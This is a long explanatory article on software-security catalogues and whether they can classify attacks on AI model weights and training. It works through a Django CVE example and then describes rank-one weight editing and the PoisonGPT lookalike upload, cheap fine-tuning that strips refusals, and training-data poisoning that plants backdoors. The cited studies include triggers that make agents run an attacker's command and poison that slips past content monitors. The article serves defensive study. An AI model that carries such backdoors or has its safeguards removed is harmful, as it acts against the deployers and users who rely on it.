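# How software-security catalogues classify attacks on AI model weights and training

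## How security catalogues record software flaws

Software-security catalogues are public reference lists that give people a common way to refer to software flaws. Five are widely used. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives each publicly known flaw its own number. CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) lists the types of mistake that produce such flaws. CVSS (Common Vulnerability Scoring System) scores a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 based on its features. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) republishes the CVE list and adds scores and lists of affected products. The OWASP Top 10 ranks the broad risks that web developers should address first. Security teams rely heavily on these catalogues to decide what to patch and in what order.

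All five catalogues were developed for software that programmers write. An AI model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers set during training, and an attacker can change that behaviour by altering the numbers or the training data, without touching any program code. Security specialists disagree about how far catalogues made for code can describe such attacks. The question is easier to judge after seeing how the catalogues record an ordinary flaw.

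### A number for every flaw

In the late 1990s every security tool had its own names for flaws. MITRE, a not-for-profit US research corporation, ran into this problem when it tried to merge the output of several tools into one database. *The Development of a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities and Exposures* (Baker, Christey and colleagues, 1999) gives the example of NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One scanner ran 13 checks for NFS flaws, while one database had 20 entries and another had 4. A single flaw went by three different names. Steven Christey, who co-founded CVE, recalled in Route Fifty's *CVE* (2009) that a tool advertising 400 vulnerabilities covered about as many distinct problems as one advertising 200.

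The remedy was a common list to which each database could map its entries. The number of mappings needed to translate directly between databases grows roughly with the square of the number of databases, while a shared list requires only one mapping per database. For 20 databases, that means 20 mappings instead of 190. Christey and his colleague David Mann proposed the idea in January 1999, and the list opened to the public that September with 321 entries, according to the CVE Program's *History*.

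MITRE's team also decided to leave classifying, scoring and ranking flaws to others. They had studied the existing classification schemes and found no consensus on any of them, so they settled for a list that Baker and colleagues called "merely a concordance or index". Each entry needed only a number and enough description to tell one flaw from another.

Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024), a CVE record must include a description, a public reference, at least one affected product and the type of flaw, preferably identified by its CWE number. It should also list the fixed versions. A severity score is optional. CNAs are the organisations that write the records, and many are the companies and open-source projects whose products have the flaws. The CNA closest to the product gets the first chance to assign a number. If a flaw is already public and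 that CNA declines or doesn't respond within 72 hours, a supervising body in the programme must decide whether a vulnerability exists.

MITRE runs CVE under contract to the US government. In April 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) extended the contract hours before it was due to lapse, as Nextgov reported in *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025). Some members of the CVE board had by then announced a separate foundation, because they thought a resource used worldwide should not depend on one government. MITRE and the government have since renegotiated the contract so that it is no longer about to expire, according to Brumfield's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026).

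The growing volume of records is a newer strain on the catalogues. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, cited one running count of 97,664 new records by 14 November 2026, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. A researcher at the security firm VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to people using AI tools to find flaws. CISA responded in September with a framework for better records, though Mascellino (2026), in *CISA Charts New "Quality Era" for Global CVE Program*, noted that its proposed measures had no targets or deadlines.

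### Types, scores and rankings

A CWE entry describes a mistake that thousands of products may share, whereas a CVE record describes one flaw. MITRE also runs the CWE list, which dates from 2006 and is meant to help teams look for recurring mistakes before release. Version 5.0, released on 28 October 2026, contains 956 weaknesses according to the CWE Program's *News & Events* (2026).

An advisory council to the US government introduced the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) in 2005. At the time, suppliers graded their flaws on their own scales, so nobody could compare ratings from different suppliers. FIRST, an international association of incident-response teams, has maintained the system since then. A scorer answers a fixed set of questions about whether an attack can come over a network, how difficult it is, whether the attacker needs an account, and whether a victim has to do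 something for it to work. Further questions cover damage to confidentiality (who can read the data), integrity (who can change it) and availability (whether the system keeps working). A formula turns the answers into a severity score.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs the NVD. Its analysts used to try to add a score and a product list to every CVE record, but they can no longer keep up with submissions, which rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, even though they completed nearly 42,000 records in 2025, far more than in any earlier year (NIST, 2026). Since 15 April 2026, the NVD has still listed every record but has scheduled only priority ones for analysis. It also no longer routinely adds its own score when a CNA has supplied one.

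OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit community that first published its Top 10 in 2003 as a list short enough for web developers to read. Each category groups multiple CWE entries. OWASP now also publishes other lists, including one for applications built on language models.

### One flaw from report to patch

Django is a free framework for building websites in the programming language Python. Like most such frameworks, it keeps a site's data in a database and fetches it with commands in a language called SQL. The classic danger is SQL injection, in which the database runs data from a visitor as instructions. For example, a program might look up a user by pasting a visitor's input into the command `SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '...'`. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1`, the command gains a condition that is always true, and the database returns every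 user.

Django normally prevents SQL injection by building the SQL itself. A developer supplies search conditions, and Django joins them with a connector such as AND or OR. In 2025 a researcher noticed that the functions that accept search conditions also accepted an argument named `_connector`, whose value Django put into the SQL unchecked. If a site passed all of a visitor's search fields to those functions together, the visitor could add a field named `_connector` containing SQL.

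According to the copy of the record kept by CIRCL (2025), Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, Django's developers received the report on 20 October 2025, confirmed the flaw the same day and reserved the number CVE-2025-64459 on 4 November. They released three repaired versions at 14:00 UTC on 5 November, and the public record followed about seventy minutes later. The Django Software Foundation is a CNA, so the project that repaired the code also issued the record. A notice went out on the public mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025). The NVD entry appeared six minutes after the CVE record, according to the times in job4you's *CVE-2025-64459* (2025).

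That page also links the record to CWE-89, the entry for SQL injection, which falls under "Injection", fifth in the 2025 edition of the OWASP Top 10. OSV's *CVE-2025-64459* (2025), an entry in a database of open-source flaws, lists the severity as 9.1, or "critical", under version 3.1 of CVSS. Ease of attack contributes 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 3.89, where the four factors after 8.22 represent an attack over the network, low difficulty, no account needed and no action by a victim. Damage contributes 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)(1 − 0.56)(1 − 0)] ≈ 5.18, where 0.56 represents high damage to confidentiality and again to integrity, and 0 represents no damage to availability. The sum is 9.06, which the rules round up to 9.1.

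The attack's difficulty is rated "low", although it works only on sites that pass visitors' input along in that particular way. Under CVSS guidance, scorers assume a reasonable worst case for code that many products share, so the score reflects a badly exposed site more than a typical one. Django (2025) rated the flaw "high" in its release notes, the top of its own scale.

A scanner finds Django 5.2.7 on a site, matches it against the record and reports that 5.2.8 has the fix, so the site's owner only has to upgrade. Owners using an older series such as 4.1, which Django had stopped supporting, find only a warning in the record that the developers did not evaluate their version and that it may be affected.

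The system works well in this case because four questions have clear answers.

- What is flawed? One unchecked argument, in named functions of named versions.
- Who was not entitled to do what? A visitor may search the site but has no right to write commands for its database.
- How is it repaired? The developers added a check that rejects any connector Django does not itself define, and owners install the new version. The rest of the program behaves as before.
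- Who must be told? The developers first and in private, as Django asks of anyone who finds a flaw, and then everybody who runs an affected version.

Catalogues record flaws in the code of AI products in the same way. LiteLLM is a program that passes requests from applications to language models. Dholakia and Jaffer's *Security Update* describes a flaw reported through their bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Someone with no account could insert SQL into the field meant for an access key. Django had made the same mistake, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026) files LiteLLM's flaw under the same category, CWE-89. Version 1.83.7 fixed it. Attackers exploited the flaw, and CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)* (2026) shows that CISA added it to its list of exploited flaws on 8 May 2026, with a deadline of 11 May. The flaw did not involve a model, so the catalogues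 needed no adjustment to record it.

### Weights, training and the model file

A language model is a very large mathematical function. Software cuts the input text into short pieces called tokens, turns them into numbers, and passes those through many layers of multiplication and addition. The output is a probability for every token that might come next. The numbers the model multiplies by are its weights. Training sets the weights, and they determine what the model does with an input. A model with eight billion weights, at two bytes each, is a file of about 16 gigabytes. The program that runs the file is far smaller, and the same program can run two models that behave quite differently.

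Training happens in stages. In pre-training the weights start out random. The model predicts the next token in a passage of text, and the training software measures the error, L. It then works out, for each weight w, which direction of change would shrink the error, and takes a small step that way:

w → w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here η is the step size. The software repeats this over a body of text that is often trillions of tokens long. Engineers choose the text, the layout of the layers and the step size, but nobody chooses individual weights. The finished model can continue almost any kind of text, including kinds its makers don't want it to produce.

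Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to make a model follow instructions, hold a conversation, and refuse certain requests, such as for help building a weapon. It changes the same weights as the original training, typically with the same update rule. A trained refusal is therefore spread through numbers that also store grammar and chemistry, so an engineer cannot inspect it as a separate component. Suppliers often add filters, which are separate programs that check incoming requests and outgoing answers. Trained refusals and filters together make up a model's safeguards, but a copy of the weights includes only the trained refusals.

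That matters most for open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, whose weights anyone can download, run and change. With a closed model, the supplier (whoever releases the model) keeps the weights on machines it controls, and a deployer (whoever builds the model into a product) sends requests to those machines. Once a supplier publishes the weights, everyone who downloads them becomes a holder, with a complete copy and no obligation to run anyone's filters.

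A model file can be identified in a catalogue much like other software. It has a name, a version, a licence and a download page, other products depend on it, and a checksum can confirm that a copy arrived unaltered. A CNA could therefore fill in the "affected product" field. Flaws in the model's behaviour are harder to describe, because nobody wrote that behaviour line by line. Django's developers could point to the argument that lacked a check and add one, but there is no such line to correct when a model answers a request it should have refused. Researchers can sometimes trace a behaviour to particular weights, but the usual repair is more training, which may change other behaviour too, and testing can cover only a small sample of the inputs the model might receive. It can also be hard to establish that an answer is a defect, because the supplier conveyed much of what it wanted through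 examples rather than a specification.

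## What weight editing, safeguard removal and data poisoning do to a model

An attacker with a copy of a model can calculate new values for some of its weights or fine-tune it on their own examples. Without a copy, an attacker can still try to get text into the data a supplier will train on. This difference in access matters when a catalogue records the attacks.

### Editing chosen weights

Weight editing came out of research into where language models store facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) worked mainly with GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. Such a model completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The researchers scrambled the numbers representing the subject, "Space Needle", which usually stopped the model from giving the right answer. They then restored the original internal values one at a time to see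 which of them brought the answer back, and repeated this for 1,000 facts. Some of the influential values were just before the answer, as expected. The others were in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject's name.

That suggested a way to change a fact. The researchers treated one block of weights in a middle layer, the matrix W, as a lookup table. A list of numbers k, the key, identifies the subject. Multiplying it by W gives another list v, the value, which carries what the model has learned about that subject, so Wk ≈ v. To implant a false fact, an editor finds the subject's key k\* and a new value v\* that leads the model to the false answer, and then replaces W with

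Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v\* − Wk\*) / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

Here C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces in that layer. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, because the denominator of Λ cancels. The formula gives the change that achieves this while disturbing the layer's other stored values least, in the least-squares sense. The added term is a column multiplied by a row, which makes it a rank-one matrix, hence the name Rank-One Model Editing (ROME).

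The formula also shows what happens to other subjects. For any other key k, the output moves by

(v\* − Wk\*) × (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k\*ᵀC⁻¹k\*)

The fraction is 1 for the edited subject and 0 for a subject whose key is unrelated to the edited subject's key. For example, if keys had only two entries, C were the identity matrix (so it drops out of the formula) and k\* were (1, 0), a subject with the key (0, 1) would keep its old value, while one with the key (0.6, 0.8) would receive 60% of the change. Real keys have thousands of entries, so two subjects' keys can much more easily be nearly unrelated, but some of the change still reaches other subjects.

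Meng and colleagues measured the spillover from editing GPT-J, a six-billion-weight open model from the research group EleutherAI, using 2,000 false facts. After an edit, the model gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 99.9% of cases, and in 99.1% when the prompt was reworded. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer remained more probable in 78.9% of cases, down from 83.0% before editing. Fine-tuning on the same false statements implanted them just as reliably, but reduced the figure for related subjects to 10.3%.

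ROME changes one fact at a time, and only in one direction. If an edit makes a model place the Space Needle in Paris, changing which landmark the model names for Seattle takes a second edit. Meng and colleagues built ROME to study how models store knowledge, but they warned that people could use direct editing to add misinformation or bias. They later developed a method for making many edits at once, and *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME and other editing methods to moral judgements.

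Mithril Security, a company developing tools to prove where a model came from, demonstrated the misuse of weight editing in 2023. In *PoisonGPT*, Huynh and Hardouin used ROME to edit GPT-J so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded the edited model to Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models, under the name "EleuterAI", EleutherAI without the "h". On ToxiGen, a test concerned with toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original model's by 0.1%.

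The small difference is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a test about toxic language was unlikely to detect an altered fact about the moon landing. One question about the moon landing would have exposed the edit, but a tester would have to know which of the model's learned facts to ask about, and no general benchmark covers more than a small part of them.

Mithril also made little attempt in its experiment to deceive anyone for long. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database, the fake page warned visitors that it was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only. The database also records that Huynh acknowledged Mithril had not told Hugging Face about the upload beforehand, and that he called the model "mostly an educational example with little impact". Hugging Face disabled the page after Mithril announced what it had done. Nobody had broken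 into EleutherAI's account, and Hugging Face would have stopped an outsider from uploading to it.

Case A is the same attack with a real victim. An attacker edits a copy of an open-weight model so that it gives a false answer on one subject, then uploads the copy under a name one letter away from the supplier's. A deployer mistakes it for the original and builds it into a product. The file contains only weights, so this differs from unsafe model loading, where opening a model file runs an attacker's code.

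### Fine-tuning safeguards away

Removing a safeguard takes less precision than planting a false fact. Developers teach refusals with a comparatively small amount of training after pre-training, and further training can remove the refusals while leaving the model's knowledge in place.

The attacker needs either the weights or access to a paid service for fine-tuning a closed model. Neither has required much effort. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) collects several earlier results. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2 for under $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues removed safeguards with roughly a hundred examples. Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, and paid OpenAI less than $0.20 for the fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) uses Qi's result to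 argue that restricting open weights would leave much of the problem in place.

Those models are old, but later evidence is similar. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, found in 2025 that a few dozen examples and a few minutes were enough to remove safeguards. By then researchers had developed ways to train open-weight models to resist harmful fine-tuning, but the November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* noted that others had reversed these protections with fewer than 100 examples.

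Closed models are still better protected. A supplier that runs the fine-tuning itself can inspect the examples a customer submits, put filters around the resulting model and withdraw it if something goes wrong, but it can do none of this after publishing the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that safeguards are much easier to remove from open-weight models, but that many users lack the skill or incentive to do so.

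Researchers want to bring the effort needed to remove safeguards closer to that of full retraining. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that this work is promising but not yet robust. Leaving dangerous material out of pre-training has produced a clearer gain. In one experiment cited by *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering out text related to biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to learning those capabilities through fine-tuning as methods applied after pre-training did. Filtering limits what a model can do once its refusals are gone, but it doesn't make the refusals harder to remove. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* also warns that users can sometimes use the prompt to restore knowledge that developers made a trained model unlearn, and the same could apply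 to knowledge that filtering kept a model from acquiring.

Safeguards can also weaken without an attacker. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* notes that Qi and colleagues found some loss of safety even after fine-tuning on harmless data. This is probably because fine-tuning changes whichever weights reduce the error on the new examples, and examples about insurance claims, for instance, contain nothing that would preserve a refusal to discuss weapons. A deployer that fine-tunes a model on its own customer-service records may therefore make the model refuse less often. It could be hard to distinguish this accident from a deliberate attack by testing only the finished model.

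In case B, a holder downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes it on their own machine until it no longer refuses dangerous requests. They may or may not be entitled to make that change. The supplier's published file does not change, and the holder may keep the altered copy or share it. Case B is already common. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites analyses that found numerous open-weight models fine-tuned to carry out harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

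### Poisoning the training data

An outsider with no access to a supplier's weights or computers may still be able to influence its training data, because suppliers collect much of their pre-training text from the public web. Researchers long measured this threat by the share of the data that an attacker controlled. By that measure, large models looked fairly safe, because 0.1% of a trillion tokens is a billion tokens, far more text than most attackers could plant.

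*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), a study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the share of training data that was poisoned hardly mattered. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. In the main comparison, each model received about 20 tokens of text per weight, so the largest received more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents designed to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared in a prompt.

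They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when a text's tokens are less probable, and counted the backdoor as working if perplexity rose by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

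Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data instead. The backdoor made Meta's Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed.

Producing gibberish is a simple, low-stakes behaviour, however, and Anthropic cautioned in its summary of the study that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. It also argued that the attacker's main obstacle has always been getting a chosen page into the training data, rather than the number of documents needed, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could always make that page longer.

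Other researchers have since studied how hard it is to poison training data. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) followed planted text through web crawling, extraction and quality filtering. It found that public comments on websites were a workable way to get text into training data, while automated advertising was unlikely to succeed. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb, a large public training corpus, for pages made by Nepenthes, a tool that traps AI companies' crawlers in a maze of junk pages. Two web crawls had captured 36 of these pages, and one of the 36 was among the more than 443 million FineWeb documents. This matches the survival rate of about 3% that the researchers found when they reproduced the filters. The low rate is limited reassurance, because documents from published poisoning attacks passed the filters about as often as comparable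 clean ones.

A supplier can also screen the content of its data. However, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that training data can pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production and still make a small research model misaligned, meaning it behaves in ways its developers did not intend.

Screening is also difficult because poisoned examples that have no effect alone can take effect when combined with other data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Homeopathic Learning* with Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. They told one copy to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, containing no German, in reply to requests that mentioned the name Michael. A second copy trained only on these lists never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000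 similar lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or no name. A model trained on the combined set gave German answers to 72.0% of ordinary questions that mentioned Michael and to none of the control questions, which used other names or no name.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists resolve an ambiguity. In the poisoned data the name and the number task always occur together, so either could account for the German influence, and training tends to attribute it to the task. The clean lists show the same task without that influence, which leaves the name as the explanation. Their simple statistical model puts the strength of the backdoor, as a fraction of the original trait, at

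L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q·n_c))

where n_p and n_c are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and q runs from 0 to 1 according to how closely the two kinds match. The constants a and c represent how strongly training resists attributing the trait to the task and to the name. With the researchers' illustrative values, a = 50 and c = 1,500, the 5,000 poisoned lists alone give L ≈ 0.03. Adding 100,000 perfectly matched clean lists raises it to 0.76.

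The effect was smaller for harmful behaviour. When the poisoned examples showed a model gaming its assessment, the rate of misaligned answers under the trigger rose from 6.7% to 15.7%. The language models were small, and the clean data had to resemble the poison. The German answers disappeared when the researchers replaced all the clean number lists with general instructions. Even so, a reviewer who checks a suspicious batch of data by training a test model on that batch alone could wrongly judge it harmless.

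In case C, an outsider publishes web pages designed to give a model a backdoor. A supplier's crawler collects them among a vast number of other pages, and the supplier trains and releases a model without noticing. The outsider never enters the supplier's systems or handles its weights. The evidence that this could work is less direct than the evidence for case B because it comes from experiments where researchers poisoned the training data themselves.

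### Whether a backdoor survives later training

Case C also depends on what happens after pre-training, because a supplier fine-tunes a model heavily before releasing it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would persist after this fine-tuning. They found that further pre-training on clean text slowly weakened a different backdoor, one that made a model switch from English to German.

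In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) extended the test to a finished product. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, of which at most 0.1% were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent, which carries out tasks by issuing commands on a user's computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker had chosen.

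The backdoor survived, and more strongly in the larger models. When the trigger was ordinary text that might occur on a victim's own machine, the largest agent, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle size and 13.1% for the smallest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest agent's rate was only 10.5%. These figures count a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. That gives a higher rate than counting single attempts would, but an agent in wide use would meet the trigger many times.

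The poisoned share in those runs was hundreds of times larger than that in the 250-document experiment. But Hu and colleagues still recorded some successes when they cut the share to 0.0005%, or roughly 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 that Souly and colleagues used. Whether success keeps rising in much larger models is unknown.

By contrast, *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that a backdoor planted during one stage of fine-tuning almost stopped working after a later stage with clean data. The results may differ because the poison entered at different stages of training, but the backdoors also had different purposes. One made an agent run a command, and the other made a model comply with harmful requests. Even when a backdoor's success rate is near zero, the weights may still hold some trace of it that further training could revive. A supplier that finds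 poison in its pre-training data therefore cannot assume that its usual fine-tuning has removed the effects, and retraining from scratch is expensive.

### What cases A, B and C have in common

The three cases involve different actors with different access, but they share four features that distinguish them from an ordinary software flaw.

- No program code changes. The software that runs the model is the same before and after, so a scanner that checks software versions has nothing to find. In case C, the supplier's training program also works exactly as its developers intended.
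- Ordinary tests still pass. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on general ability tests after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. Case B is a partial exception, because anyone who asks the altered model for something dangerous will soon notice that it no longer refuses. The supplier, however, has no way to test a copy on the holder's machine.
- Detection is statistical. If the altered behaviour appears on a proportion p of the prompts that a tester draws from, n random prompts will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so a 95% chance of seeing it at least once takes about 3/p prompts. For a behaviour that one prompt in a million sets off, that is three million. A checksum gives a definite answer in case A, but only to a deployer who knows which file is genuine, and it shows that the weights differ without showing what the difference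 does. In case C the supplier has no clean version of the model to compare with.
- Derived models may inherit the change. A straight copy carries it in full, and a deployer who fine-tunes the copy starts from the altered weights, with the uncertain results described above for backdoors. Developers also train new models on the outputs of existing ones, a practice called distillation. The German experiment by Clarke and colleagues worked in this way, and they cite other research in which backdoors passed from one model to another, as well as a finding that filtering the content of the outputs did not reliably prevent such transfer. In experiments of that kind, where the outputs have no visible connection with the trait, both models had to start from the same weights, so the risk is greatest within a family of related models.

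## Whether a model can have a vulnerability in the CVE sense

A flaw gets a CVE number only after a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) decides that it is a vulnerability. Django's developers could make that decision about a flaw in Django within a day. For altered weights, a CNA first has to decide whether a model can have a vulnerability.

### What the CVE rules require

The CVE Program's rules, last revised in August 2026, define a vulnerability in two parts. The first describes an instance of "one or more weaknesses in a Product" that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second is broader and covers any conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". A security policy is a rule about who may do what, and an implicit one need not be stated. For example, site owners who used Django never had to declare that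 visitors may not write database commands.

The definition does not limit a product to program code. Since 2024, the rules have also barred CNAs from deciding whether to assign a CVE number based solely on the type of technology, and AI and machine learning are among the examples listed. At a workshop for CNAs that October, the CVE Program (2024) presented the change as opening CVE assignment to cloud services, AI and any other technology.

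A condition reported in a model should also have a security impact, such as giving an attacker more access or making a system less available. The record can identify the affected product by date instead of version. CNAs should assign numbers "whether or not a Fix is available". If a supplier considers something a vulnerability in its own product, other CNAs should agree. A CNA that can't decide after a good-faith effort should assign the number anyway, so that people can refer to the issue while they debate it.

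### NVIDIA's argument against CVEs for models

NVIDIA, a chipmaker that also distributes software for running models, thinks models should almost never receive CVE numbers. Its *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* sorts the problems proposed for model CVEs into three groups: flaws in the software around a model, supply-chain problems such as tampered weights, and statistical behaviour such as memorising training data.

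1. A vulnerability is a weakness in a product that breaks a guarantee of confidentiality, integrity or availability.
2. A model is a mathematical object in a static file, so exploitable flaws are in the programs that load and use it.
3. During most attacks the model does what it always does, which is turn inputs into outputs. The fault lies with an application that let hostile inputs through or revealed too much in its outputs.
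4. All models are open to the same families of attack, so a number for one model gives its users nothing to act on.
5. Checks on where weights and data came from deal with tampering better than CVE records do.

NVIDIA applies two tests to decide whether a model has a vulnerability in the CVE sense. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended function in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the issue is specific enough to that model that a CVE number would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers no to both in almost all cases. Its one exception is deliberate poisoning of training data, which can plant a reproducible backdoor in a particular weight file. Even then, it thinks supply-chain checks are often the better tool.

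NVIDIA's main comparison is with blind SQL injection, in which an attacker extracts a database's contents one bit at a time. The attacker might ask whether the first letter of a password comes before M, watch how the site responds, and then ask about a narrower range. The database answers every query correctly, so a CVE record names the application, whose flaw was to let a stranger send queries. NVIDIA argues that someone who copies a model by sending it thousands of prompts exploits the same kind of mistake.

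The comparison with software vulnerabilities works well for copying a model using its answers, and fairly well for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. The assumptions behind the comparison are less certain when an attacker has changed the model.

NVIDIA's version of the definition leaves out the part about security policies. That omission matters because suppliers guarantee very little about how a model will behave, but customers still expect, for example, that strangers can't give orders to an agent running on a customer's computer. The CVE Program's full definition covers a violation of that expectation even if the supplier never guaranteed it.

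The premise about static files would also rule out vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which are static files until a computer loads them. NVIDIA is right about unsafe model loading, where converting the file to a safer format removes the danger without changing the weights. But at least one CVE record concerns a flaw that a supplier fixed by changing a model. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, cite CVE-2019-8760, a Face ID flaw that Apple fixed by "improving Face ID machine learning models". NVIDIA could fairly reply that the affected product was Face ID as a whole.

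The larger problem with the claim that a model under attack is working as designed is that the phrase has two meanings. It can mean that the software multiplies the weights correctly, or that the model behaves as its supplier intended. In the first sense, every model works as designed, even if an attacker produced its weights. So does malicious software, because a processor runs a backdoored program as correctly as a clean one. NVIDIA's own test question refers to the model's "intended inference function", which makes sense only under the second meaning.

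On that reading, many odd answers remain hard to classify because suppliers never fully specified what they wanted. A backdoor is easier to classify, even without a specification, because no supplier intends a phrase chosen by a stranger to take control of its customers' agents.

NVIDIA's point about usefulness is stronger, although the rules don't exclude a flaw merely because it is universal. If there is no secure way to use a specification, CNAs must assign a single number for it. CVE-2004-2761 covers MD5, an algorithm for computing short fingerprints of files, because attackers can make two different files with the same fingerprint. Developers could replace MD5 with a better algorithm, but no language model is known to resist every hostile prompt. A CNA could therefore assign a number for jailbreaks in general, but it would be of little use. A number for a poisoned model would be more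 useful, because its users can switch to a clean one if they know which file to avoid.

Checks on origin have a similar limit. A supplier can digitally sign its weights so that deployers can confirm a copy is genuine, which would expose the lookalike in case A. In case C, however, the supplier itself trained the backdoor into the model and would sign the file in good faith. Checking the training data might have kept the poison out, but once the model is in use, deployers need a warning because the file will pass every authenticity check.

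Another objection is that models are unpredictable. StackAware's podcast episode *How should we track AI vulnerabilities?* opposes a CISA suggestion that AI engineers track flaws in models with something like the CVE system. It argues that CVE records are already noisy and that AI systems are non-deterministic, so the same prompt can produce different answers. This variation comes mostly from the software that picks each token at random from the model's probabilities, while the weights stay fixed. CNAs already record flaws in ordinary software that depend on timing and work only on some attempts. A record for a backdoor would have to give a success rate and the test conditions, but this extra work is no reason to withhold a CVE number.

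### The xz backdoor and case C

Ordinary software has a close precedent for a genuine release with hidden behaviour. xz is a set of tools for compressing files, and many Linux systems include its library, liblzma. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2024-3094*, the official release packages contained malicious code from version 5.6.0 onwards. The build process for liblzma extracted precompiled code from a file disguised as test data and used it to change functions in the library. The altered library could intercept and modify the data that other programs exchanged with it.

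Red Hat, a Linux company that is also a CNA, assigned the CVE number, as OSV's entry shows. It identified two affected versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, and found the packages in Fedora 41 and Fedora Rawhide but in no version of its commercial product, Red Hat Enterprise Linux. An administrator could tell from this whether a machine was at risk and, if it was, go back to a version before 5.6.0, which did not contain the code.

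The record is evidence against excluding supply-chain compromises from CVE. The CVE Program's rules expressly allow CNAs to treat a product as vulnerable if someone has modified it to become malicious, with trojan horses, backdoors and "similar supply chain compromises" as examples. The attacker had also hidden the malicious program in what looked like data, so a rule exempting data files from scrutiny would have worked poorly here.

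Case C resembles xz in the ways that matter to a user. The real supplier released the product under its own name, even careful users received the altered version, and the supplier would disown the hidden behaviour on learning of it. But in Case C, an outsider published web pages that the supplier's own training turned into a backdoor, and nobody modified a finished model. On a strict reading, the rule on modified products might not apply. A CNA could instead rely on the general definition, because a trigger that lets an outsider direct someone else's agent violates an implicit security policy, however it got there.

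Whether a backdoor counts as a vulnerability also depends on what it makes the model do. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's command has an obvious security impact. One that makes a model produce gibberish arguably reduces availability. One that makes a model praise a particular brand of shoes might have no security impact, and a CNA could reasonably decline to assign it a CVE ID.

The greater obstacle is proving that a vulnerability exists, since CNAs need "reasonable evidence" of one. For xz, investigators could extract the malicious program and show which functions it changed. For a model, someone would have to discover the trigger and show that it reliably produces the behaviour, or find the poisoned pages in the training data and trace their effect on the model. Case C fits the CVE definition, as NVIDIA acknowledges in its exception, but a supplier or researcher might rarely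 have enough evidence to request a CVE number.

### Lookalike models and case A

In Case A, as in xz, a deployer trusts something an attacker has changed, but here the attacker has changed only a copy of the model's weights. The supplier's original remains intact on its own page, so a CVE record naming it as affected would be false and could lead deployers to remove a safe product.

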